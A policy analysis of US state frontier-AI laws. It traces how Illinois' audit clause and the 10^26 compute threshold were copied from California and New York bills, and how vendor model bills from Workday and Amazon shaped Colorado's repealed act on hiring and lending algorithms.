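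The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* draws on both earlier laws. It requires a framework to describe how a company "approaches" ten topics, using California's verb rather than New York's stronger one. The whistleblower section also follows California's law. The 72-hour deadline, the $3 million cap for repeat violations and the duty to file a statement of ownership follow New York's.

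Illinois repeats what looks like a mistake in New York's text, and a shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared deadline. Both texts define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model", even though both penalise anyone who operates one without filing the ownership statement.

The engrossed Illinois text contains two separate reporting duties. A developer must report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. News reports and legal summaries often merge these duties, as if an emergency simply shortened the deadline for informing the state from 72 hours to 24. For example, if a company learns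 at 9 a.m. on Monday that a model outside its control has injured someone and may injure others, it must warn a suitable authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and report to the two state offices by 9 a.m. on Thursday.

### What the auditor checks

From January 1, 2028, each large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor every year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the duty applies. The auditor must have staff or contractors with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result.

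The auditor may see any material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, without taking notes or copies. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

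The audit covers the duties in one section of the act, which include writing and following a framework, publishing a report on each new model, and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk. It does not directly cover the duty to report incidents to the state, because that duty is in another section.

The auditor also does not have to decide whether the framework is any good. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each model for help with biological weapons and to have a senior officer review the results before release. The tests show that a new model gives dangerous help, and the officer reads the results and approves the release anyway. The company has done everything it promised, so the auditor should find that it complied. If the officer never saw the results, the auditor should report a deviation, even if the model was harmless.

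Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the bill. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), he acknowledges that a company could follow its own framework and still release something risky. He wants outsiders to judge whether models are ready for release.

A compliance audit also works poorly on vague promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points to phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can satisfy by doing nothing. Audits may encourage such wording, because a precise promise is easier to break. But an auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so its published report could show how little of the framework can be checked.

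Checking compliance is still worthwhile. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House pledges could score only what companies had disclosed, but an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a company ran the tests it described. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to follow its framework, and an audit would give the attorney general evidence of such a failure.

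### The audit clause from bill to bill

The Illinois audit clause comes from California's SB 1047 bill. *SB 1047*, a 2024 staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed adding third-party audits from 2028. A later version of the bill moved the start to January 2026, but Newsom vetoed it.

New York's first version of RAISE reused the clause six months later. It included the same requirements for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls and a signature from the lead auditor. It also corrected SB 1047's mistaken phrase "certifying the results of the auditor" by changing "auditor" to "audit". The bill no longer contained the clause by the June vote.

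The audit requirement returned to California in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require annual audits from 2030. The committee's *SB 53* (2025) explains that the governor's expert group had recommended outside assessments and that the delay would let a young auditing industry grow. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told Bloomberg Law in *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would define their own protocols and "then they will have to follow them".

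The audit requirement stayed in the bill for less than two months. The committee's September analysis lists its removal first among changes made to "address opposition concerns", which also included a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In CalMatters' transcript of a hearing that month, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a witness from Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. The state chamber of commerce and several technology groups still objected. The changes may have helped secure Newsom's signature, but the transcript does not show which ones his administration had requested.

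| Bill | First audits due | What the auditor would check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | 2026 | Safety duties, including a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act, New York, March 2025 | When the act took effect | Safety duties, including a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Clause removed by June |
| SB 53, California, July 2025 | 2030 | The developer's compliance with its own protocol | Clause removed in September |
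| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | 2028 | The developer's framework, model reports and public statements | Enacted |

Illinois combined wording from both abandoned clauses. The opening sentence of the Illinois clause, including the 90-day rule for newly covered companies, is nearly the same as New York's first version. The test of whether a developer has "substantially complied" and the summary due within 30 days match the clause that the California Legislature dropped from SB 53. Wisor's group, the Secure AI Project, may well have brought the wording to Illinois, since it co-sponsored SB 53 and he worked on the Illinois bill. Any drafter could also have found both clauses in public records.

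SB 1047, New York's first version and the Illinois bill all call for an audit of compliance with the requirements of "this section", but the copied phrase covers less in the Illinois bill. In the two older bills, that section also barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so an auditor would have had to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. The Illinois section has no such ban, so an auditor would mainly check whether the company kept its own promises.

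Illinois also added stronger rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, but it weakened other audit provisions. The older bills let the attorney general demand the unredacted audit report, while the engrossed Illinois text gives the state a redacted version. SB 1047 would also have fined auditors for dishonest reports, and the Illinois bill has no equivalent.

### Why the clause survived in Illinois

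The trade associations fought the audit in Illinois much as they had in California. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told a committee in May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, arguing that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors or settled methods.

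Their objection is stronger against an audit that judges whether a company's tests are adequate than against the kind Illinois adopted. Checking whether a company ran a promised test requires much less judgement than deciding whether the test was sufficient. Terms such as "substantially" and "material" still leave room for argument, and an auditor who depends on a handful of possible clients may not want to interpret them strictly, whatever the rules on payment. The audits start in 2028, which gives the industry time to develop methods, though two years less than California's draft would have allowed.

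Support from the companies that would have to pay for the audits was probably more important. According to Dougherty, OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill in the legislature. In California, Anthropic had supported SB 53 while OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI still preferred a federal law, but its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators in April that California, New York and Illinois could lead with "aligned frameworks". The bill suited OpenAI's wish for matching state laws because it was made from two existing ones.

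The template also made the audit easier to add. The main developers already had to publish frameworks in California, and apart from the audit, the Illinois bill required little that was new to them. In Braun and Gilardi's terms, the cost of the new policy was close to that of the audit alone. SB 1047 had combined its audit with several other disputed duties, so supporters had to defend all of them at once.

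Illinois legislators had also seen more of what the newest models could do. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model from the public. The House passed SB 315 unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Nobody has shown which of these conditions was decisive. Pritzker's willingness to sign may have mattered as much as any company's support, because in California and New York the hardest bargaining was with the governor.

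Didech has also introduced a broader bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which would require both large chatbot providers and frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It includes third-party audits only for frontier developers.

### A ceiling in New York and a floor in Illinois

New York provides better evidence of a ceiling than California did, because its governor cut back a stronger bill that legislators had already passed, substituting text from the template, California's SB 53. AI companies had urged her to follow that law. Bores told City & State New York that some in the industry had claimed it was "the ceiling on AI safety".

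The strongest defense of using SB 53 as a template is that Hochul might otherwise have vetoed the RAISE Act. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, from which RAISE took much of its language, and SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made alternative she could sign. If so, the template saved New York's law but also weakened it. But if Hochul wanted a bill, she could also have negotiated from the text passed in June. SB 53 made it easier to start from a weaker text, and legislators then had to bargain for provisions they had already passed.

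The concessions that Bores and Gounardes won show that this ceiling was not rigid. They presented the result as proof that a state could go beyond SB 53, and New York's law does so on reporting deadlines, penalties for repeat violations and rulemaking. But it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protections, so it does not meet the test for a floor.

Illinois does meet that test. Its law keeps California's main duties and whistleblower protections, takes New York's faster deadline, and adds an audit that neither state requires. Its framework duty starts later, in 2028, but the delay has little effect while California's framework duty already binds the same developers. The faster deadline that Bores and Gounardes won in New York became part of the template for Illinois, even though New York's final law was weaker than they wanted.

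Because the three laws bind largely the same companies, the strictest version of a duty can have effects beyond its own state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the laws together a patchwork, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard. Both descriptions can fit the audit requirement. Only Illinois requires an audit, but if a developer uses a single framework nationwide, an outside auditor will check the same promises the developer makes to Californians and New Yorkers.

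SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed would both have banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but none of the three enacted laws includes such a ban. The audit requirement could return because the companies had already accepted frameworks for auditors to check, whereas a release ban would require them to accept someone else's judgement of what is safe enough.

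## The training-compute threshold: a number copied from law to law

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois cover only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The number comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, which used it to set which companies had to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California enacted SB 53 with the same number eight months later.

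### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the total number of additions, multiplications and similar operations that chips carry out while training a model. People often confuse it with the speed of the chips. CSIS, for instance, defines the unit as operations per second, but the legal thresholds apply to the total for the whole training run.

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

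C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure listed in the AI model database kept by Epoch AI, a research institute. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but Meta would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to reach the American threshold of 10^26.

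### From a reporting duty to a safety law

The order (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require companies training models above the threshold to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. It did not require companies to change their models. The order also used 10^26 in a planned rule that would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models.

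SB 1047 attached much heavier duties to the compute threshold, including a kill switch and outside audits. In the three state laws now enacted, the threshold triggers reporting duties and, for large developers, an enforceable safety framework.

The wording of the later thresholds almost certainly comes from the order. SB 53 and the Illinois bill both repeat its phrase "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and Morrison Foerster describes New York's definition in the same terms. Two drafters might choose the same round number independently, but they would be unlikely to both add "integer or floating-point". McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* also traces the Illinois threshold to the order. The threshold probably reached Illinois through SB 53.

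The 2023 order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. California's SB 53 and the Illinois bill have no equivalent, and both cover only general-purpose models. A specialised model for designing viruses could therefore have crossed the order's lower threshold and still fall outside both measures, even though they were written to prevent catastrophes.

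European negotiators also used Biden's order as a benchmark, according to CSIS, but they set their main threshold ten times lower. Crossing it triggers duties to assess and reduce risks, which are heavier obligations than the order imposed. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told developers that crossing either threshold would mean spending "a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

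### The added revenue test

State legislators have always combined compute with a financial test to decide who should bear the heaviest duties. SB 1047 applied to models that had also cost at least $100 million to train, and New York's first versions of RAISE used a similar test. SB 53 replaced training cost with a $500 million revenue test, which New York and Illinois later copied.

The revenue test counts affiliates, so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $300 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028 could therefore release a very powerful model in 2028 and not take on the heavier duties until January 2029. Until then, it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents.

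### Why 10^26?

The order does not explain the number. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from September 2024, gives the best available account. People who had drafted such rules called the threshold an imperfect starting point for separating the best systems of the time from a more powerful next generation. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was about five times higher.

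Senator Scott Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold in a letter to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. He argued that it excluded models that could not cause critical harm, on the evidence from their release and testing. This is a reasonable basis for a reporting rule, but it reflects only which models people had experience with by 2023. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a stand-in for risk.

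People who worry more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one choose a much lower threshold. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. MIRI, a research institute concerned with extreme risks from AI, chose these limits because it is uncertain how much compute dangerous abilities require. Its proposal would have prohibited the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

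### How many models are above the line?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no models exceed the 10^26 threshold and that the threshold is "several orders of magnitude" beyond current training runs. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's data to count three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS found about fifteen more between the European and American thresholds.

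No publicly available model met the threshold in September 2024, according to ABC News, but at least one had by the time California enacted SB 53. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to cross the threshold, and puts it at 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Brookings is therefore wrong that models fell several orders of magnitude short. Even GPT-4 was within a factor of five of the threshold.

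Three is a better answer, but probably too low. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from hardware, cost or test scores. It considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of three, and its speculative ones only to within a factor of 30. An earlier Epoch AI list, from mid-2025, put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American line, and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, above it. The same list had 33 models over the European line, nearly twice as many as CSIS found a year later, partly because it included eight for which Epoch AI had no figure.

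It is even harder to tell whether newer models exceed the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, estimates that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were sized for 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute. If their developers used that much, both models are above the threshold. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that around 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. It projected more than 200 by 2030.

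### Why the number ages

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest training run uses 25 times as much compute after two years, and a threshold originally set at the frontier ends up well below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A rule meant for a few exceptional models would then also cover many ordinary ones.

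Developers are learning to get the same abilities from less compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies run many experiments to find efficient methods before committing to a long training run. Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028, so a developer could then build an equally capable model without coming under any of the state laws.

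Distillation lets a developer stay much further below the threshold. If a company trains a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens generated by a larger model, the formula gives about 5 × 10^22 operations, roughly 2,000 times less than the threshold. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later changes to the same model, but has no express rule for adding the compute of a separate "teacher" model. CSIS doubts that the distillation clause New York dropped would have solved the problem, because developers might find other ways to make small models powerful.

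The laws do better at covering the training that follows pretraining, the first long run. SB 53 and its copies include compute for fine-tuning and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The 6ND estimate for pretraining can miss this compute, so a developer has to add it separately. None of the three laws counts the compute used when someone runs the model. OpenAI's o1 and similar "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before answering, and this extra compute can make them much more capable without adding to the legal total.

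### Who can change it

Biden's order treated 10^26 as an interim figure. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace it with its own technical conditions and then update them regularly. State legislators copied the number, but most gave officials less power to change it.

| Text | Who can change the compute line | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Commerce Department | No known change before the order's revocation |
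| SB 1047, 2024 | A state agency, by yearly regulation | None, because the governor vetoed the bill |
| SB 53, 2025 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027 |
| RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The legislature, and possibly the new state office | None, because the act takes effect in 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | The legislature, after a report that may suggest changes | First report due by January 1, 2029 |
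| EU AI Act, 2024 (10^25) | European Commission | No known change |

SB 1047 provided for yearly regulations, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. SB 53 has only an advisory review by the state's Department of Technology. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, shows no reports filed so far. New York's office can make rules, but a regulator cannot normally rewrite a definition in a statute.

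The bill Illinois enacted is weaker still, because it copies California's threshold but not the requirement to review it. The state's emergency management agency must include "recommended updates to this Act, if any" in a yearly report, but it has no specific duty to review the threshold. The Illinois General Assembly's *AI Safety Measures Act*, a separate bill that stalled in May 2026, would have required a state department to review the definitions.

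The European system is more flexible. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, and the EU's AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, which brings it under the same duties as one above the threshold.

California's reviewers must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but badly on the third, as the uncertainty over GPT-4.5 shows. The reviewers must also align with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. California originally took the 10^26 threshold from a federal order, and if Congress copied it from the states, California would have a federal reason to keep it.

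### Convention or lock-in?

The best argument for the threshold is that it is easy to apply. A developer can estimate its compute from its plans before it buys any chips, whereas testing for dangerous abilities takes experts and a finished model. A small company whose budget is far too low for 10^26 operations can tell without a lawyer that it is exempt. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, accepts that compute does not capture exactly what regulators want, but he told ABC News that it was "sort of the best thing we have" and that its flaws did not justify doing nothing.

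The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also defends the limited scope, but only if California keeps updating its definition of "frontier". California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

The threshold has been a fairly harmless convention for deciding which companies to regulate. The leading developers probably all have at least one model above it, and using the same threshold across laws saves them from making three different calculations. It works less well for deciding which models to regulate. A company covered by SB 53 could train a highly capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and would not have to publish a risk assessment for it.

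Legislators could reduce this gap without adding much burden for small companies. A high compute threshold was once the main protection for start-ups, but the $500 million revenue test now spares them the heaviest duties wherever the threshold is set. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25, a start-up that crossed it would face only the basic reports and incident duties. Large developers would have to assess more models, many of them harmless, so a power to designate particular models might be even better. The EU already has both the lower threshold and that power.

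No state has tried to change the number and failed, so this does not yet prove lock-in. But each copy has made a change harder. Legislators in three states would now have to act to change it everywhere, and a state that acted first would give up some of the uniformity that led New York to copy California. Officials could have revised Biden's interim figure without Congress, but officials in California and Illinois can only recommend a change.

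## Hiring and lending algorithms: a vendor's model bill and Colorado's repealed act

Few companies train models large enough to cross the compute threshold, but many more use software to help decide whom to hire, lend to or insure. In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on such software, but repealed it in May 2026, about seven weeks before it was due to take effect. The act took much of its structure from state privacy laws, most of which follow a bill that Amazon reportedly wrote.

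### A privacy bill that failed in Washington and passed in Virginia

California passed a broad consumer privacy law in 2018, and the next year legislators in Washington state took up their own bill, modeled on the GDPR. A Microsoft policy director marked up the final draft and crossed out sections he disliked, according to *Laboratories of Capture*, a report by Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland for the political reform group Issue One. The state attorney general's office wanted a private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law, but legislators left it out. The bill died in April 2019.

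Virginia passed a similar bill in 2021. In *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund trace the bill to the Washington draft and report that an Amazon lobbyist handed it to the sponsor. Both groups campaign for stronger privacy laws, but their claim has support from Reuters, which reviewed confidential company documents for *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* and reported that Amazon itself wrote the Virginia bill. When Reuters asked about lawmakers' criticism of its lobbying, Amazon repeated that it preferred one federal privacy law to a "patchwork" of state rules.

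The Virginia bill passed in about six weeks, and its framework spread quickly to other states. By April 2021, *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (Feathers, 2021) had found bills in 14 states that used the same framework or a weaker one. Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah later enacted versions of the Virginia bill. Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield later told Vermont legislators that everyone had urged him to follow Virginia but "no one could explain why Virginia was the model".

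Kentucky comes close to meeting the full test for a ceiling. Westerfield's stronger bill passed the state senate in 2023, but the legislature enacted a Virginia-style law instead, and he testified that the template was the argument he kept hearing. In Maryland, Senator Sara Love testified that an industry coalition had returned her bill with edits that would have turned it into Virginia's law, Delaware's, or another on the same model. Maryland still passed a law in 2024 that limits how much data companies may collect and bans the sale of sensitive data.

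Other states also added to the text. Connecticut's 2022 law lets people use a browser setting to opt out of data collection on many sites at once. Oregon amended its law in June 2025 to ban the sale of precise location data, according to EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025). EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund scored the 19 state laws passed by the end of 2024, giving Maryland 52 points, Virginia 11 and Iowa 4. The scores reflect the groups' own priorities, but the wide gap shows that states using the same basic framework could end up with very different laws.

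Most state laws still include no private right of action, apart from limited exceptions such as California's for data breaches (Byte Back, 2026). Connecticut's Bob Duff proposed a right to sue in 2020, but the law his state passed two years later omitted it. Its sponsor, Senator James Maroney, called the final wording a compromise shaped in talks with the same industry coalition that edited Maryland's bill.

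No state passed a comprehensive privacy law in 2025. Alabama, Louisiana, Oklahoma and Vermont each passed one in 2026, bringing the total to 23. Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) describes all four as largely Virginia-style. Vermont's is stricter in several ways, such as requiring companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Alabama's leaves out the written risk assessments that the other three require. All four leave enforcement to the attorney general, who must first give the company 30 to 60 days to fix the problem.

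### From controllers and processors to developers and deployers

Privacy laws distinguish controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. Goodloe (2025), testifying to the US Senate for BSA, a trade group of business software companies, said that every comprehensive state privacy law draws this distinction. AI bills similarly distinguish developers, which build a system, from deployers, which use it to make decisions about people.

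BSA promoted the roles of developer and deployer for AI by analogy with controller and processor for privacy. It listed the two pairs alongside each other in comments to the Federal Trade Commission in 2022, and took the same message to state legislators in 2023 with a presentation called *AI Snapshot*. One slide covers developers and deployers, and another, headed "Leveraging Privacy", covers impact assessments, in which a company records what a system is for, what harm it could do and how the company has reduced the risk.

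The structure was borrowed, and we can identify who passed it on, although a trade group's slides cannot prove what any one drafter had in mind. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's current AI law, offers firmer evidence because it takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" directly from the state's privacy act.

Consumer privacy law was an awkward starting point for rules on hiring. The four privacy laws of 2026 all exclude data that companies process in an employment context, and Colorado's older privacy act also has exceptions. Copying the definition of "consumer" alone would have left out the people a hiring law most needs to cover, so SB 26-189 had to add that the term includes employees and job applicants. It also had to set aside some of the privacy act's exceptions so that applicants could correct their records.

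The roles do not match perfectly either. A processor is supposed to follow its client's instructions, so privacy law puts most of the responsibility on the client. A company that buys hiring software usually gives the vendor few instructions about how to rank people and may be unable to find out how the ranking works. The vendor therefore has more control than the analogy suggests. By June 2026, BSA itself was promoting a third role, the integrator, which builds another company's model into its own product.

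### Workday's model bill

Workday sells human resources software to more than half of the Fortune 500. In March 2024, The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* revealed that the company had been circulating a confidential model bill among state legislators. The Record found that legislators in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington state had introduced bills with very similar language within about five weeks of each other.

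The model bill would require impact assessments but not independent audits, and companies could do the assessments themselves. It would not let workers sue. Its most disputed phrase limits the rules to tools that someone has built, marketed or modified to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as whom to hire. That phrase appeared with slight variations in all six states' bills.

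Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and chooses one person. The ranking alone eliminates the other 950 applicants, because nobody reads their applications. The employer can still argue that the recruiter made the decision, so the software was not the controlling factor and the rules do not apply. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the wording "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said an employer using that loophole would not have to tell applicants about the tool, so they would have little reason to challenge the employer's claim.

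Workday defends the distinction, arguing that the law should treat a decision controlled by AI differently from one made by an informed person who uses the software's analysis and remains accountable. That is reasonable if the person examines each case, but the phrase would also exempt employers whose recruiters never look past the first page of a ranking. The company calls impact assessments a "tried and tested tool" and points out that the California bill gave oversight to two state agencies. It also says it has worked on AI regulation since 2019.

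Workday had a direct interest in how legislators drew this line. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, had sued the company, alleging that its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs and put Black, disabled and older applicants at a disadvantage. Workday said the suit had no merit.

How the wording reached the states is only partly known. Maroney said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies, and had spoken to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator whose bill Workday had helped to shape. Bauer-Kahan quoted a Workday lobbyist in her press release. A year later she led the committee that added outside audits to SB 53, so using a company's template on one bill did not commit her to the company's views on the next.

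Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. If that is true, someone else brought the text to those states, possibly Maroney's multistate working group, which he had convened to align state privacy laws and was now using for AI. A Workday executive presented the company's ideas to the group on March 1, 2024, but legislators had already introduced all six bills by then, so the presentation itself cannot explain them.

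### A search for three model bills

Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, looked for copies of model bills on a larger scale. The team, from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), collected 1,804 AI bills introduced in Congress and state legislatures between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They compared each one with Workday's model and two others. One was the Online Civil Rights Act, which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law published in December 2023. The other was the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act, which ALEC finalised in August 2024.

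The team's software split the texts into sentences and ignored any shorter than ten words. It searched each bill for the passage closest to each sentence of the model bill, and scored the match by how many characters someone would have to delete and insert to turn one into the other. For example, replacing 20 characters in a 100-character sentence takes 20 deletions and 20 insertions. That is 40 edits out of 200 characters in the two versions, so the score falls to 80%. A bill counted as highly similar if at least ten of the model bill's sentences scored 80% or more.

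| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total | Where the matching bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | Congress (5), Illinois (2), Massachusetts (2), New York (2), Washington (1) |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 | Illinois (3), California (2), New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington (1 each) |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah (1 each) |

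The 25 matches amount to about 1.4% of the bills. The team compared the bills with only three models and not with one another, so this figure doesn't measure the overall rate of copying in AI legislation. If an Illinois legislator copied a page of a California bill, the study would miss it unless the page originally came from one of the three models.

The denominator also includes many bills that were unlikely to match. More than 500 deal with deepfakes and other synthetic content, and more than 500 set up task forces. The subject group closest to the Workday and Lawyers' Committee models covers consumer protection and rules for automated systems, and it contains 319 bills. If all 21 matches with those two models fell in that group, the match rate there would be about 6.6%.

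Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the study's ten-sentence threshold, even though its sponsor had received Workday's model and The Record found that key language in the bill matched the model nearly verbatim. A phrase such as "the controlling factor" can decide whom a law covers, but it adds at most one or two sentences to the count. The team also analysed only the latest version of each bill, so it could not detect text that a legislator had copied and later removed. To keep the analysis on topic, it cut bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around AI keywords, which left an average of 23% of their text. The measure can miss structural borrowing entirely, such as the division between developers and deployers.

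A match also doesn't show who copied whom. The Lawyers' Committee published its model in December 2023, but four bills from that year match it. Perhaps the bills came first, legislators amended them after the model appeared, or both groups drew on an older text, such as the 2022 federal privacy bill, which had civil rights provisions. Pham and colleagues raise the same problem with Workday's model, since the 2023 bills may have influenced the company's text.

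The clearest match is the AI Civil Rights Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2024. It follows the Lawyers' Committee text almost sentence by sentence but omits a part on data security. The ACLU endorsed the bill, and one of its lawyers criticised Workday's model in The Record. These positions are relevant to the study's interpretation, though the same numerical test applied to all three models.

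Matches with Workday's model bill fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025. The 2025 figure covers only three and a half months, although many legislatures introduce most of their bills by then. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition may have discouraged legislators. Another possible reason is that Colorado had enacted a law by 2025, so drafters no longer needed an unpassed model.

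### Colorado's 2024 act

Connecticut's SB 2 passed the state senate in 2024, but the governor threatened a veto and the House never voted on it. Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado senator in Maroney's working group, sponsored a closely related bill, SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed that May. Washington's privacy draft had also become law in a different state.

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, consequential decisions in areas such as hiring, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Companies that used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk-management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year. "Substantial factor" is broader than Workday's "controlling factor" because a ranking can be a substantial factor even if a person makes the final choice. Colorado therefore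 adopted the framework that software companies favoured but left out its most criticised loophole.

In September 2024, the industry group BSA (2024) told a Colorado task force that it appreciated the act's distinction between developers and deployers, its impact assessments, its risk-management programmes and its enforcement by the attorney general alone, but it also asked for changes.

Legislators elsewhere soon introduced similar bills. Virginia's legislature passed one in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. When Pham and colleagues used software to sort their 1,804 bills into 12 topics by vocabulary, the most prominent words in one topic were "risk", "high", "deployer", "developer", "decision" and "consumer". The examples in that topic include 2025 bills from Georgia, Iowa, Maryland and Vermont. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that any of these bills were based on Colorado's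 act, but it shows how common the framework had become.

Polis had signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. They failed to agree on revisions, and in an August 2025 special session postponed the start from February to June 30, 2026. Then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in federal court.

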